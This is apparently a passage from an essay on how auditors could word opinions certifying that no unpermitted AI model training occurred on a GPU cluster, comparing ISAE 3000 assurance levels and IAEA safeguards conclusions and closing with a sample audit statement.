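Accountants already distinguish between similar kinds of statement. They often use IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* to report on matters other than past financial statements. Ciferi, an online guide to the standard, explains its two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is comparable to a financial audit, the auditor states that the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects". Limited assurance takes less work, mainly inquiries and analysis, and the auditor says only that "nothing has come to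 our attention that causes us to believe" otherwise.

The auditor can give a positive opinion on controls, because they can test a scheduler rule directly. "No evidence of training was found" is a negative conclusion, and a careless auditor could write the same sentence. The opinion should therefore say how many known training jobs the auditor ran as tests and how many the audit's methods detected.

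The phrase "in all material respects" is hard to apply to a no-training claim. A company's accounts can contain small errors and still be sound, but training a single adapter makes the claim false. The two sides have to decide what counts as material, for example by stating a size, as the third opinion does.

The smallest training run the auditor can rule out depends on the evidence. If the operator is honest and no linked group used more than 2,000 GPU-hours outside a permit, the usage records alone support a limit of about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, which is what 2,000 GPU-hours give at the H100's full 8-bit speed. That is a twentieth of a GPT-3-sized run, but nearly twice the amount needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. The auditor could rule out that smaller run only by assuming a lower speed or by looking inside the jobs.

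An auditor who doesn't trust the operator's records usually can't give the third opinion, because power readings alone can miss too much hidden work.

### How nuclear inspectors word it

The IAEA has to report every year on things it may not have seen, and its wording depends on how much access it had. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places.

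| Situation in 2023 | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements, evaluation complete | 74 | All nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities" |
| Both agreements, evaluation unfinished | 62 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Treaty member without a comprehensive agreement | 4 | None |

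For the first group, the IAEA found "no indication" that the state had diverted declared material, misused declared sites or kept anything undeclared. It then drew a positive conclusion from those findings, a step that is never part of limited assurance. For the 45 states in the third row, the IAEA says it can't give credible assurance about undeclared activity, even though it looks for signs of such activity. The distinction became important after 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

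Jobs that pass through a cluster's scheduler correspond to declared nuclear material in IAEA safeguards. An auditor who has checked only those jobs should write that "declared jobs" complied. To write about all the cluster's computing, the auditor also needs a complete inventory and measurements that would reveal work outside the scheduler. This wider statement seems to take time even with full access, since evaluations of 62 states are unfinished. Morocco received the equivalent conclusion for the first time for 2024, according to the IAEA. An auditor could reasonably wait until the second or third audit period to make the wider statement.

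When inspectors lack access, the IAEA reports that it doesn't know. In a confidential report on Iran in autumn 2026, the agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that Iran blamed American threats for the stalled inspections, and that the agency acknowledged attacks on the sites had created an unprecedented situation. These circumstances did not change the agency's conclusion. Likewise, if a flood destroys a cluster's logs, the auditor should decline to give an opinion for the missing days, even though nobody did anything wrong.

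The IAEA also fixes in advance how much material matters. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. No such figure exists for training, and the harm a small fine-tuning run can do depends mostly on the model and the data. The auditor and operator should still agree on the stated size before the period starts. Otherwise they may be tempted to look at the evidence first and then choose the smallest size it supports.

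States that earn the broader conclusion can move to lighter inspections. Similarly, an operator with several clean audits could get fewer re-runs in its queue of reviewed programs, where the work rarely changes.

For a cluster with an honest operator, the three opinions fit into one statement:

> The auditor examined the claim that no job on the cluster's 1,024 GPUs trained a model from 1 to 30 April, apart from work under permits 038 to 041. The operator applied the agreed scheduler rules throughout, except for 40 minutes on 17 April, when an administrator suspended the time limit. The auditor checked all nine jobs that started during those 40 minutes. The scheduler refused all 20 test jobs that broke the rules. Except for one unresolved case, the auditor found no indication that any job outside those permits trained a model. The GPU measurements flagged 57 of 60 small training jobs run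 as tests. The auditor opened 212 cases and explained 211. In the unresolved case, the saved program was incomplete, and the job's 32 GPU-hours would have been enough to fine-tune a model. No linked group of accounts trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^22 operations outside a permit. The auditor relied on the operator's usage records and GPU readings, which a dishonest operator could have falsified. The methods can't detect the merging of models and may miss training that uses only forward passes. This opinion doesn't cover what recipients did with exported text.
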